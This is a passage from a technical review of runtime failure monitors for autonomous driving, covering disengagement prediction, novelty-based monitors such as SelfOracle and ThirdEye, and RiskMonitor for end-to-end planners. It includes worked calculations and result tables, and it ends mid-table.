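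Kuhn compared monitors that use three kinds of input. The first reads the vehicle state, which consists of speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and turning rate. The second uses a camera and receives the differences between four greyscale images taken a second apart, which highlight moving objects and remove most of the unchanging background. The third reads the sequence of planned paths, each of which covers the next three seconds. In one example, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left and gave up, and then the human had to take over. Because some earlier recordings lacked planned paths, Kuhn added another month of driving for the third monitor and for the final comparison, which used 2,624 disengagements.

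| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| Average of all three monitors | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined monitor detected more than 86% of the failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false-positive rate below 15%. This is the earliest prediction the design allows, because each recording starts ten seconds before the event and the monitor needs three seconds of input. Planned paths were more useful than vehicle state when the disengagement was at least three seconds away. Vehicle state was slightly better in the last three seconds, when the car's movements began to show the problem.

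On the original dataset, Kuhn also tested two methods that do not learn from recorded failures. One measured disagreement among five steering networks and reached an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.917 for the camera monitor. It did no better than guessing when predicting failures seven seconds ahead. The other, Arguing Machines, compares the car's steering with that of a separately trained network. According to Kuhn, it had predicted a Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy in its original tests, but its accuracy on the BMW recordings was 56.6%.

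These results are further evidence that ensemble disagreement is a weak warning signal with camera images, but they aren't conclusive. Kuhn trained the five networks on recordings of the BMW's successful driving, so they were not copies of its driving system and may have been confident in places where that system was not.

### What the monitor may have learned

Cars drove more slowly on average before a disengagement than in successful stretches. The vehicle-state monitor appears to have relied on this, since it tended to raise false alarms in slow but successful driving and to miss failures at higher speeds. Speed helps predict disengagements, but this may be partly because it separates complicated city streets from open roads.

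The combined monitor may have used a similar shortcut. Its accuracy was almost as high seven seconds before a disengagement as just before it. A monitor that had learned to recognise difficult places would show this pattern, because a busy junction is visible well before anything goes wrong. Such a warning is still useful, but it doesn't predict whether the policy will fail on this particular drive through the junction. A stricter test would compare each disengagement with an uneventful drive through the same place.

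Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The test on the original dataset used 255 sequences of each kind, which suggests that the split kept overlapping samples from the same sequence together. Kuhn doesn't say whether it also kept whole drives or locations together. If the cars passed the same construction site for weeks, disengagements there could appear in both the training and test data.

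The 89.1% accuracy doesn't describe how the monitor would perform on an ordinary drive, because half the test sequences end in a disengagement, a far higher share than in normal driving. If a car has one disengagement an hour and the monitor makes one decision for every ten seconds of driving, an hour contains 359 uneventful stretches. A false-positive rate of 15% would then produce about 54 false alarms an hour. With 86% recall, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

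Kuhn states that a monitor trained on past failures will struggle with new kinds. If the car enters an unfamiliar environment, its vehicle state may show no sign of trouble until it is too late. TUM's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* also says that the system can predict only kinds of situations it has seen before. Other failures, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, may be impossible for any monitor to predict.

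### Why disengagements are better labels, and how they are biased

A disengagement comes from a drive in which the automated system was in control and its errors affected what happened next. A harmless difference in route doesn't count, and a policy's failure to brake is no longer masked by a human controlling the speed. For a manual disengagement, the label also reflects a trained person's judgement that the situation was unsafe. Test drives need safety drivers anyway, so these labels cost almost nothing extra.

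When a driver takes over, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo suggesting that about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. It also notes that some drivers intervene more readily than others. A monitor trained on drivers' decisions therefore partly learns how cautious those drivers were.

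Automatic disengagements have a different bias, because they follow rules that the car already applies. A monitor that predicts them can give an earlier warning, but it won't find dangers that the rules don't cover. Kuhn points out that manual disengagements show what the car missed. The monitors still learn from both kinds together, and Kuhn leaves separating the two kinds to future work.

Outside supervised test drives, many disengagements are unrelated to failure. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems on real roads. They excluded cases where the driver wanted to turn or change lanes, had to stop for something the system could not handle, such as a red light, or acted for unclear reasons. This left 6,206 cases, or 38%. A monitor trained on the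 full set would learn to predict many ordinary turns.

The recordings may also contain the human's reaction. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to intervene before the system switched off. If BMW's safety drivers did the same, the vehicle state just before some disengagements already reflects the driver's braking or steering. A monitor could then detect the takeover instead of predicting it. This could inflate accuracy in the final moments, though it is unlikely to explain the results seven seconds ahead.

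Some failures never lead to a disengagement, because the driver doesn't notice the car's mistake or decides to wait. The recording is then labeled a success. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that better automation probably makes drivers less able to intervene when they need to. The labels could therefore become less reliable as the software improves and failures become rarer.

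### How long drivers need to take over

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take control from an automated car. They define takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In the largest collection of results they cite, the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the mean was 1.14 seconds.

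Hecker and colleagues' monitor looks two seconds ahead, which could therefore be enough for an alert test driver but is less than the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds. Kuhn's seven seconds leave about four seconds after an average reaction. But a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

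A driver who has moved the wheel or a pedal may not yet have the situation under control. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if their speeds stayed the same. In 78.5% of these takeovers, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

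In takeover experiments, researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take control, the same as Kuhn's longest lead time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint report doubts about whether this is enough, and list experiments whose recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers can need a longer warning at higher speeds or when they are doing something distracting. But a driver warned very early may see nothing wrong and take the warning for a false alarm. This would be a serious problem for a monitor that already raised dozens of false alarms an hour.

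Kuhn's averaging also shortens the warning when something happens suddenly. If the monitor's raw output jumps from 0 to 1, the three-second average takes about 1.6 seconds to pass 0.5. If a danger becomes visible four seconds before the disengagement, the driver would get only 2.4 seconds of warning, less than the average takeover time. An automatic response such as braking would not have to wait for the driver. Kuhn also proposes that the car could switch to a more cautious driving mode after an alarm, while the monitor checks whether the predicted risk falls.

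## SelfOracle and its successors: monitors trained without examples of failure

Kuhn's monitors needed more than 2,500 disengagements for training, and they predict new kinds of failure poorly. SelfOracle, a monitor for lane-keeping policies that imitate a human driver, needs no examples of failure. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained it only on camera images from normal driving. It computes a novelty score for each new image and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

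### Reconstruction error

SelfOracle's main component is an autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its input. The first half compresses an image into a short code, and the second half rebuilds the image from that code. Because the code is much smaller than the image, the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as where the edges of the road usually are. A network trained on sunny roads can therefore copy a sunny road accurately but will probably copy a snow-covered one badly.

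For an image $x$ and its copy $x'$, with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels, the reconstruction error is the average squared difference:

$$r=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

If every value in the copy is off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.04. SelfOracle averages the error over several recent frames, so one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. It doesn't use the policy's steering or internal representation, so it works with any policy trained on similar images, but it has no information about which images cause that policy to make errors.

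### A threshold from normal driving

An engineer first chooses a false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ that is acceptable in normal driving. The threshold is the reconstruction error that normal images exceed with probability $\varepsilon$. To find it, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on the training images:

$$f(r)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,r^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta r)$$

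Here $\alpha$ controls the curve's shape and $\beta$ its scale, and the gamma function $\Gamma$ makes the total probability equal 1. The choice has a theoretical basis. If the error in each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, with a different spread for each pixel, the sum of the squared errors approximately follows a gamma distribution. The fit uses maximum likelihood, which picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed errors most probable. If $F(r)$ is the probability of an error no larger than $r$, the threshold is

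$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

In one example, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues obtained $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=392$, which gives a mean error $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.038. The thresholds follow from the fitted curve.

| Accepted false-alarm rate | Threshold | Threshold divided by mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.70 |

An average error of 0.060 would raise an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting. (The published fitting equations use $\beta$ as a scale instead of a rate. That would change the units of the error but not the ratios in the last column.)

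### SelfOracle's simulator tests

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator with three steering networks, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2. Each network drove two laps on each of three closed tracks in eight conditions, for 72 drives in total. One condition was the sunny weather of the training data. The other seven added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or a combination of these, and each effect grew and faded over 60 seconds. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road, after which the simulator put the car back on the track.

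The researchers then scored the alarms on recordings of these drives. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before a failure. The table gives results for one of the two best versions, the variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the codes.

| Setting | Failures detected | False-positive rate in changed conditions | False-positive rate in normal conditions |
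|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

In their introduction, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues report the 77% detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but their results table lists 4.6%. With three-second windows, a driver would get roughly 55 false alarms an hour at 4.6%, and about two at the stricter setting's rate of 0.2%.

The fitted curve predicted the false alarm rate well at the 5% setting in familiar weather on the training tracks. In changed conditions, the rate more than doubled, and only 28% of alarms were correct. The researchers explain that these drives looked different from the training data even when the weather was too mild to cause a failure.

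Like AutoIntervene's percentiles, a threshold set this way does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Another version of SelfOracle used a recurrent network, which predicts each frame from earlier ones. It ranked the windows at least as well as the variational autoencoder, with an average precision of 0.33 versus 0.32, but its threshold at the 5% setting was so high that it detected only 10% of failures.

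SelfOracle's average precision remained fairly high even when the alarm had to come about six seconds before the failure. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the anomalies in the tests increased continuously and smoothly. As rain gets heavier, for example, the images become unusual well before the car leaves the road. An early alarm may therefore show only that it is raining, and it would also sound if the car got through the rain safely.

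### ThirdEye: monitoring what the policy attends to

SelfOracle can miss a failure when the road looks normal but the policy is bad. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore monitors the policy's attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The influential pixels cluster along the lane edges in normal driving, but more of them may lie in the background before a failure.

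If $f(x)$ is the steering angle for image $x$, the map consists of the derivatives of $f$ with respect to each pixel. These derivatives can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\eta_k)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is random noise, and $n$ is 20. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues tried three ways to turn the map into a score. The first takes the map's average brightness, the second takes the average change since the previous map, and the third measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the map. As printed, the formula for the second score lets increases and decreases cancel, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the road to the trees without changing the map's total brightness.

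ThirdEye sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does. Its test used 349 failures of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. Rain, snow, fog and darkness caused about a third of them. The rest occurred in sunny weather, with versions of the network deliberately trained with faults such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues compared the monitors by their F3 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives more weight to recall:

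$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

A monitor with 50% precision and 100% recall scores 91%, while one with 100% precision and 50% recall scores only 53%. This weighting reflects the view that a missed crash is much worse than a false alarm, but a monitor can therefore score well while raising many false alarms.

ThirdEye's two best scoring methods each reached an F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. The method that measures changes between maps had 99% recall but only 44% precision. In one drive in good weather, a car controlled by a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's passed the threshold only after the car had left the road.

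The gap between the two monitors may be smaller than reported. For the most extreme weather, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues list SelfOracle's precision as 23%, its recall as 87% and its F3 as 33%. But the F3 formula gives 68% for that precision and recall, which would raise SelfOracle's overall average F3 from 57% to about 69%.

### Dropout sampling and ensembles on the same failures

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with dropout sampling and ensemble disagreement. It used recordings from the earlier studies, which contained 265 failures, and applied the gamma method to every score. The table averages the results over three groups of failures (extreme weather, moderate weather and damaged networks) and over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

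| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | over 100 times as long as an ensemble |

The ensemble of five detected as many failures as the ensemble of 50 in about a seventh of the computing time, but raised more false alarms. Both performed worse when they had to warn earlier. The larger ensemble detected every failure one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. At the simulator's speed of 30 miles an hour, the car covers 40 metres in three seconds.

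SelfOracle's autoencoder needed 27.6 GB of memory, while the 50 networks needed 1.37 GB. SelfOracle's high memory use may be due more to its implementation than to the method.

SelfOracle now ranked above ThirdEye, the reverse of the 2022 result. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change in scores to their detection windows, which they matched to each recording's frame rate. They also chose the best threshold setting for each method. Because the rankings are this sensitive to scoring, a small difference between two monitors is weak evidence that one is better. The ensemble's lead is larger, but Grewal and colleagues chose the best ensemble sizes using the same failures they report results on.

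The high precision also has a narrow meaning, because Grewal and colleagues describe counting false alarms only in sunny laps driven by the undamaged network, with one such lap for each group of failures. They appear to have set the thresholds using the same laps. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it snowed would have achieved perfect precision and recall on the snowy drives. SelfOracle's original test was stricter because it counted false alarms in bad weather that the car handled safely.

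Grewal and colleagues also trained the ensembles separately from the network that drove the car, and ran them on recordings of its driving. When the driving network was a damaged one, the ensemble could only measure how much a group of undamaged networks disagreed about the same images, not the damaged network's own uncertainty. This probably worked because a damaged network soon steers the car into a position that was absent from the undamaged networks' training data.

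### The objection: unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

A policy may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters for image classifiers. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every image from outside the training distribution and no others, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch.

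One of their examples shows both kinds of mistake. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. Suppose the network receives 1,000 images of each kind, and the detector flags all the brightened ones.

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened, flagged | 196 | 804 |
| Ordinary, not flagged | 63 | 937 |

The detector catches 196 of the 259 errors, a recall of 76%, but its precision is 19.6%. It already detects novelty perfectly, so a better novelty detector wouldn't help.

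Guérin and colleagues repeated the simulation in 54 settings with three kinds of unfamiliar image. When the images showed objects that the network had no category for, every flagged image was an error by definition. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most settings, because the network also misclassified familiar images. It missed more when the researchers changed the brightness, blurred the images or reduced their resolution. Six real monitors also ranked differently on novelty detection than on error detection.

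Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-guided aircraft landing, repeats the point that novelty detection is at best a rough proxy for error detection. The survey also identifies a weakness specific to autoencoders. An autoencoder and a policy can learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder may accurately reconstruct an image on which the policy errs.

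It is also hard to decide what counts as a wrong steering prediction. Every predicted angle is slightly off, and Ferreira and colleagues note that some errors don't affect what the system does. The tests of SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensembles avoid this problem by counting failures (collisions and road departures), so the objection to them concerns which failures they include.

### The reply, and a test on a physical car

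Engineers can train a novelty monitor before the policy has failed. They don't need to list the dangers in advance, and the monitor may react to a condition that nobody thought to label. A monitor trained on failures lacks these advantages, and its predictions can become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, using a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car with a front camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. They counted a frame as unsafe if an overhead camera showed that the car was too far from its intended path. They trained a network on normal drives to predict whether the car would be safe up to 50 frames later. Then they tested it in darkness, with blurred, delayed or frozen images, and with random disturbances to steering and throttle.

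In the table, the AUROC for reconstruction error measures how well that error separates each condition from normal driving. The AUROC for the safety predictor measures how well the predictor separates safe from unsafe frames within a condition.

| Condition | Safe frames | AUROC of reconstruction error | AUROC of safety predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52.5% | | 0.944 |
| Darkness | 63.4% | 0.899 | 0.676 |
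| Blur | 70.7% | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 47.6% | 0.813 | 0.763 |
| Delayed or frozen images | 42.6% | 0.809 | 0.756 |

The trained predictor became much less reliable in all four conditions, none of which it had seen in training. Reconstruction error detected all four. Steering faults don't alter the camera image directly, but they were detectable because they pushed the car into positions from which the track looked unfamiliar. This could also explain why ensembles detected damaged networks in the Udacity tests. Dropout sampling did no better than guessing (a mean AUROC of 0.485), though Mao and colleagues applied it to the safety predictor, not the steering policy.

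The column of safe frames also supports the objection. Dark or blurred frames were safe more often than normal ones, so an alarm on every such frame would have predicted danger poorly. These shares may partly reflect how the researchers collected the drives, since the normal set was roughly half safe and half unsafe. But they show that a score can detect darkness well and still be a poor predictor of whether the car is about to leave the track.

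Mao and colleagues use the novelty score to decide how far to trust the safety predictor. If the predictor's probability of safety is $p$, its log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$. The method divides them by a number $T$ that grows with the novelty score $\rho$:

$$T=T_0\exp(w\rho)$$

$T_0$ and $w$ are fitted constants, and the full version adds a second score based on the car's controls. Suppose the predictor gives a 95% chance of safety, which is log-odds of 2.94. If an unfamiliar image gives $T = 2$, the log-odds halve to 1.47 and the probability falls to 81%. The correction also moves predictions of danger towards 50%, so it reduces certainty without treating novelty itself as a sign of danger.

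This reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction is right. In the disturbed conditions, the error fell from 0.162 to 0.116 when Mao and colleagues added the novelty score to a version that already averaged predictions over altered copies of each image. Adding the second score did not significantly improve it further. They did not use the corrected probability to control the car, which they leave for future work.

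### From snow to ordinary traffic

Ferreira and colleagues write that monitors of a network's input work well if engineers can clearly define the network's intended conditions and the network reliably avoids errors within them. The Udacity tests nearly met both requirements. The researchers kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without failing, so almost every failure of an undamaged network had to happen in unfamiliar weather or darkness. The damaged networks failed in sunshine by drifting towards the edge of the track, where the view also becomes unfamiliar. In both groups, the cause of the failure or its first effects changed much of the image.

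A danger in ordinary traffic may change only a small part of the camera image. A pedestrian who covers 250 pixels of a 200-by-66 image takes up 1.9% of its area. If the autoencoder's error is five times its normal level on those pixels and normal elsewhere, the average error rises by about 8%. In the example from SelfOracle, an alarm at the 5% setting requires a rise of 46%. Snow that raises the error by 50% across the whole image would trigger the alarm, even on an empty road where the car drives well.

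Other dangers don't look unusual. A car 20 metres ahead is a common sight, and it is harmless if both cars are moving at the same speed. If the car ahead has stopped and the policy fails to brake, a collision is imminent. A single image may look the same in both cases, so an autoencoder that processes one frame at a time can't distinguish them.

Results from more realistic driving also suggest caution. Ensemble disagreement predicted disengagements only weakly on Kuhn's BMW recordings. Dropout sampling and ensembles also predicted collisions poorly in the tests of RiskMonitor, a monitor that reads a planner's outputs. Novelty scores were weak predictors of failures by the end-to-end planner VAD.

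## RiskMonitor: predicting collisions from a planner's outputs

RiskMonitor is a small network that predicts whether an end-to-end planner's path will bring the car too close to another road user. The danger depends on where both will be over the next few seconds, which the planner already estimates by forecasting the movements of other road users and planning a path for its own car. RiskMonitor takes these estimates as input. Xiong, Liu and colleagues first described the method in *CATPlan* in March 2025 and revised the paper in November 2026. Their results below come from the revision.

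### Crashes despite good perception

A monitor of this kind can work only if the planner's estimates contain signs of the coming crash, and tests of UniAD suggest that they often do. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2023) describes UniAD as a chain of networks trained together. The early networks detect and track other road users, map the road and forecast six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. The last network outputs a plan of six positions half a second apart.

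*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tested UniAD in simulated scenarios with another car in its way. When that car was stationary and 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD detected it in 97% of cases, but the path from its planning network led to a crash in 87.8% of these runs. With a simple rule that braked for any detected object in a corridor ahead, the crash rate was 9.6%.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, found the same weakness in another simulator, HUGSIM. In the 182 runs where UniAD hit a car, Look kept UniAD's perception but replaced its planning network with a conventional planner, which searches for a drivable path around obstacles and optimises the car's movement along it. This planner completed the route in 31 of those runs, so UniAD's perception had been good enough there. The other 151 runs don't show that perception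 was at fault, because the conventional planner also makes mistakes and some of the crashes may have been unavoidable.

### The collision loss

Hu and colleagues train UniAD's planning network to match a human driver's path, but they add a penalty for plans that overlap other road users. The supplement to *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* defines this collision loss as

$$L_{\text{col}}(\hat\tau,\delta)=\sum_{i,t}\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(\hat\tau_t,\,w+\delta,\,l+\delta),\;b_{i,t}\big)$$

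Here $\hat\tau_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $w$ and $l$ are the car's width and length, and $b_{i,t}$ is the box around road user $i$ at that step. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The safety margin $\delta$ enlarges the car's box. UniAD's training sums three versions of the loss, with margins of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre weighted 1, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively.

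The table gives the loss at a single step for two invented plans. All cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide.

| Plan | IoU, no margin | IoU, 0.5 m | IoU, 1 m | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into the space another car occupies | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| Passes a parked car with 0.3 m to spare | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

RiskMonitor predicts only whether the loss is positive, so both plans get the same label. The largest margin adds a metre to the car's width and length, or half a metre on each side. A plan that passes a parked car with 0.6 metres to spare would therefore be labelled negative.

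This label makes positives far more common than crashes. The share of positives was 8.09%, while Hu and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.31% for UniAD on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The gap suggests that most positives are close passes, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because Hu and colleagues count collisions after a final optimisation step moves the plan away from occupied areas. None of the plans led to a real crash, since a human was driving when the data were recorded. Even if the planner had been driving, it would have replaced each plan long before the car reached the end of it.

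The collision loss still avoids two problems with measuring deviation from an expert. It is positive if the planner fails to brake for a slower car, and zero if the planner takes a clear route that differs from the expert's. But the loss covers only collisions with other road users, so a plan that drives off an empty road or runs a red light at an empty junction has a loss of zero.

### Training a network to predict another network's loss

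*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) introduced a small module that predicts the loss of a larger network. The purpose was to find the examples most worth labelling, since the larger network probably gets an example wrong if its predicted loss is high. The module combines the outputs of several of the network's layers into a single number. The module and the network train at the same time.

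Xiong and colleagues instead freeze the planner's weights while the monitor learns. For each recorded frame, they compute the collision loss from the planner's plan and the paths other road users actually took, and this loss determines the label. On the road, the monitor has to make its prediction without knowing where other road users will go.

Because the planner is frozen, engineers can add a monitor to a finished planner without making its driving worse. But if they retrain the planner, they would also have to retrain the monitor, as with SafeDAgger.

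A small network can find errors that UniAD didn't avoid, even though UniAD was trained on the same loss. UniAD also has to imitate the human driver, and on ordinary recordings this rarely conflicts with avoiding collisions. It can therefore do well in training by continuing smoothly along the road, without learning to react when something is in the way. The monitor has only one task, and it learns from cases where the plan conflicts with other road users' movements. Ljungbergh and colleagues found many such cases, in which UniAD forecast another car's path correctly and planned to drive through it.

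### Internal tokens and relative paths

RiskMonitor-T, one of RiskMonitor's two variants, reads the planner's tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network uses internally to represent the plan and the other road users. In UniAD, each road user's token has 256 numbers. These numbers can encode the road user's type, speed and likely movements, but the monitor has to learn from examples how they relate to a collision.

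RiskMonitor-G also receives each road user's predicted path relative to the plan. Suppose the planner intends to continue at 10 metres a second and a car is 20 metres ahead. The table shows the predicted gap if that car is stationary and if it is moving at the same speed.

| Time | Planned distance | Gap, stationary car | Gap, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
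| 1.5 s | 15 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 0 m | 20 m |

The two cases are easy to tell apart in these numbers, whereas RiskMonitor-T has to extract the same information from the tokens.

An engineer could also apply a fixed rule to the gaps and raise an alarm whenever the predicted paths overlap. This rule needs no training, but it depends on accurate forecasts. Hu and colleagues report an average error of 0.71 metres for UniAD's vehicle forecasts, even counting only the best of the six paths for each vehicle. That is more than the half-metre margin on each side of the car, so the rule will often misclassify a close pass. A trained monitor can learn how reliable the forecasts are in different situations, if its training data contain enough of those situations.

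### Handling rare positives

With 8.09% positives, there are about 11 negative frames for every positive one. Most of the negatives are easy, such as an empty road, but together they can dominate an ordinary training loss. Xiong and colleagues use focal loss, which reduces the weight of frames that the monitor already gets right:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the monitor gives to the correct label, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weight falls. With $\gamma=0$, this is the cross-entropy loss that SafeDAgger's monitor uses. Suppose the monitor gives an empty road a 95% chance of being safe and a dangerous plan a 20% chance of being dangerous. Under cross-entropy, the losses are 0.051 and 1.61, so the dangerous frame counts about 31 times as much. With $\gamma=2$, the losses are 0.00013 and 1.03, so the dangerous frame counts about 8,000 times as much.

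RiskMonitor also uses bagging, which means training several copies of a network on different random samples of the data and combining their outputs. When there are few positive examples, a single network can depend heavily on a handful of unusual ones, and combining several networks reduces this effect. The copies resemble the ensembles in earlier sections, but they are copies of the monitor, and the alarm depends on their combined prediction of danger instead of their disagreement.

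### Results on nuScenes

Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on four end-to-end planners. The better variant of RiskMonitor had an AUROC between 90.3% and 90.8%. They compared it with a rule based on the predicted paths, with dropout sampling and with an ensemble. Dropout sampling and the ensemble predicted collisions poorly.

The four planners' AUROCs span only half a point, which is too little to show that one planner's errors are easier to predict than another's. If the test had 6,000 independent frames, of which 8.09% were positive, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 90.5% would extend about 1.8 points in each direction. The real uncertainty is larger because successive frames of one recording are very similar. If only one frame in four added new information, the interval would extend about 3.6 points in each direction. All four values are still far better than guessing.

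A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss most positive frames when it has to avoid false alarms. For example, if the scores of positive and negative frames were each normally distributed with the same variance, an AUROC of 90.5% would correspond to a recall of only about 32% at a false-positive rate of 1%. RiskMonitor's scores may be distributed differently, so its recall could be higher or lower.

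### Objects the planner never detected

Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involved an object that the planner never detected. These objects have no predicted path, so RiskMonitor-G cannot measure a gap to them. Even with perfect forecasts, a rule that checks only detected objects could catch at most 79.3% to 89.4% of the collisions, unless it happened to raise an alarm for another reason.

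A learned monitor can use slightly more information. UniAD discards a newly detected object if its confidence score is below 0.4, so the network may have picked up weak signs of an object that never appears in its output. A monitor can also learn that collisions are more common in some surroundings, such as crowded streets. But a monitor that reads only the planner's tokens and outputs can't recover an object that the cameras didn't capture or that the network lost at an early stage.

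Distance and direction affect how often objects go undetected. In tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, UniAD detected 96% of cars approaching from the side at 15 to 25 metres, but only 65% at 25 to 35 metres. It may therefore miss an object at first and detect it a second later, when there is less time to react.

A backup with its own sensors would not share all of the planner's blind spots. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency brake for intrusions too sudden for the car's main roof sensors to process in time. The brake checks a corridor in front of the car without relying on a learned planner's list of objects. In simulated trials with crossing traffic, it still missed 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have prevented, so separate sensors don't guarantee high recall.

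### False alarms per event

A driver experiences an alarm as one event, even if it lasts for several frames. Xiong and colleagues therefore also measured the rate of false alarms over time and grouped consecutive dangerous frames into collision episodes. When they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor still missed about half of the episodes.

One false alarm every two minutes is 30 an hour, which few drivers would tolerate. If the monitor triggered the brakes, each false alarm would make the car brake for no reason. The label somewhat overstates both misses and false alarms, because some missed episodes are close passes that would have ended safely and some false alarms come from plans only just outside the margin.

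The nuScenes recordings are also too short to test a threshold that would be acceptable in everyday driving. The validation set has 150 sequences of about 20 seconds each, or about 50 minutes in total. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in ten hours, engineers would need about 30 hours of driving without a false alarm.

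### Why rare failures make alarms unreliable

Most alarms from Kuhn's monitor would be false on an ordinary drive because disengagements are rare, and the same calculation works for any monitor. If a share $q$ of frames precedes a failure, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{qR}{qR+(1-q)F}$$

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one frame in 10,000 precedes a failure. The table shows what happens in a million frames.

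| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 9,999 | 10,049 |
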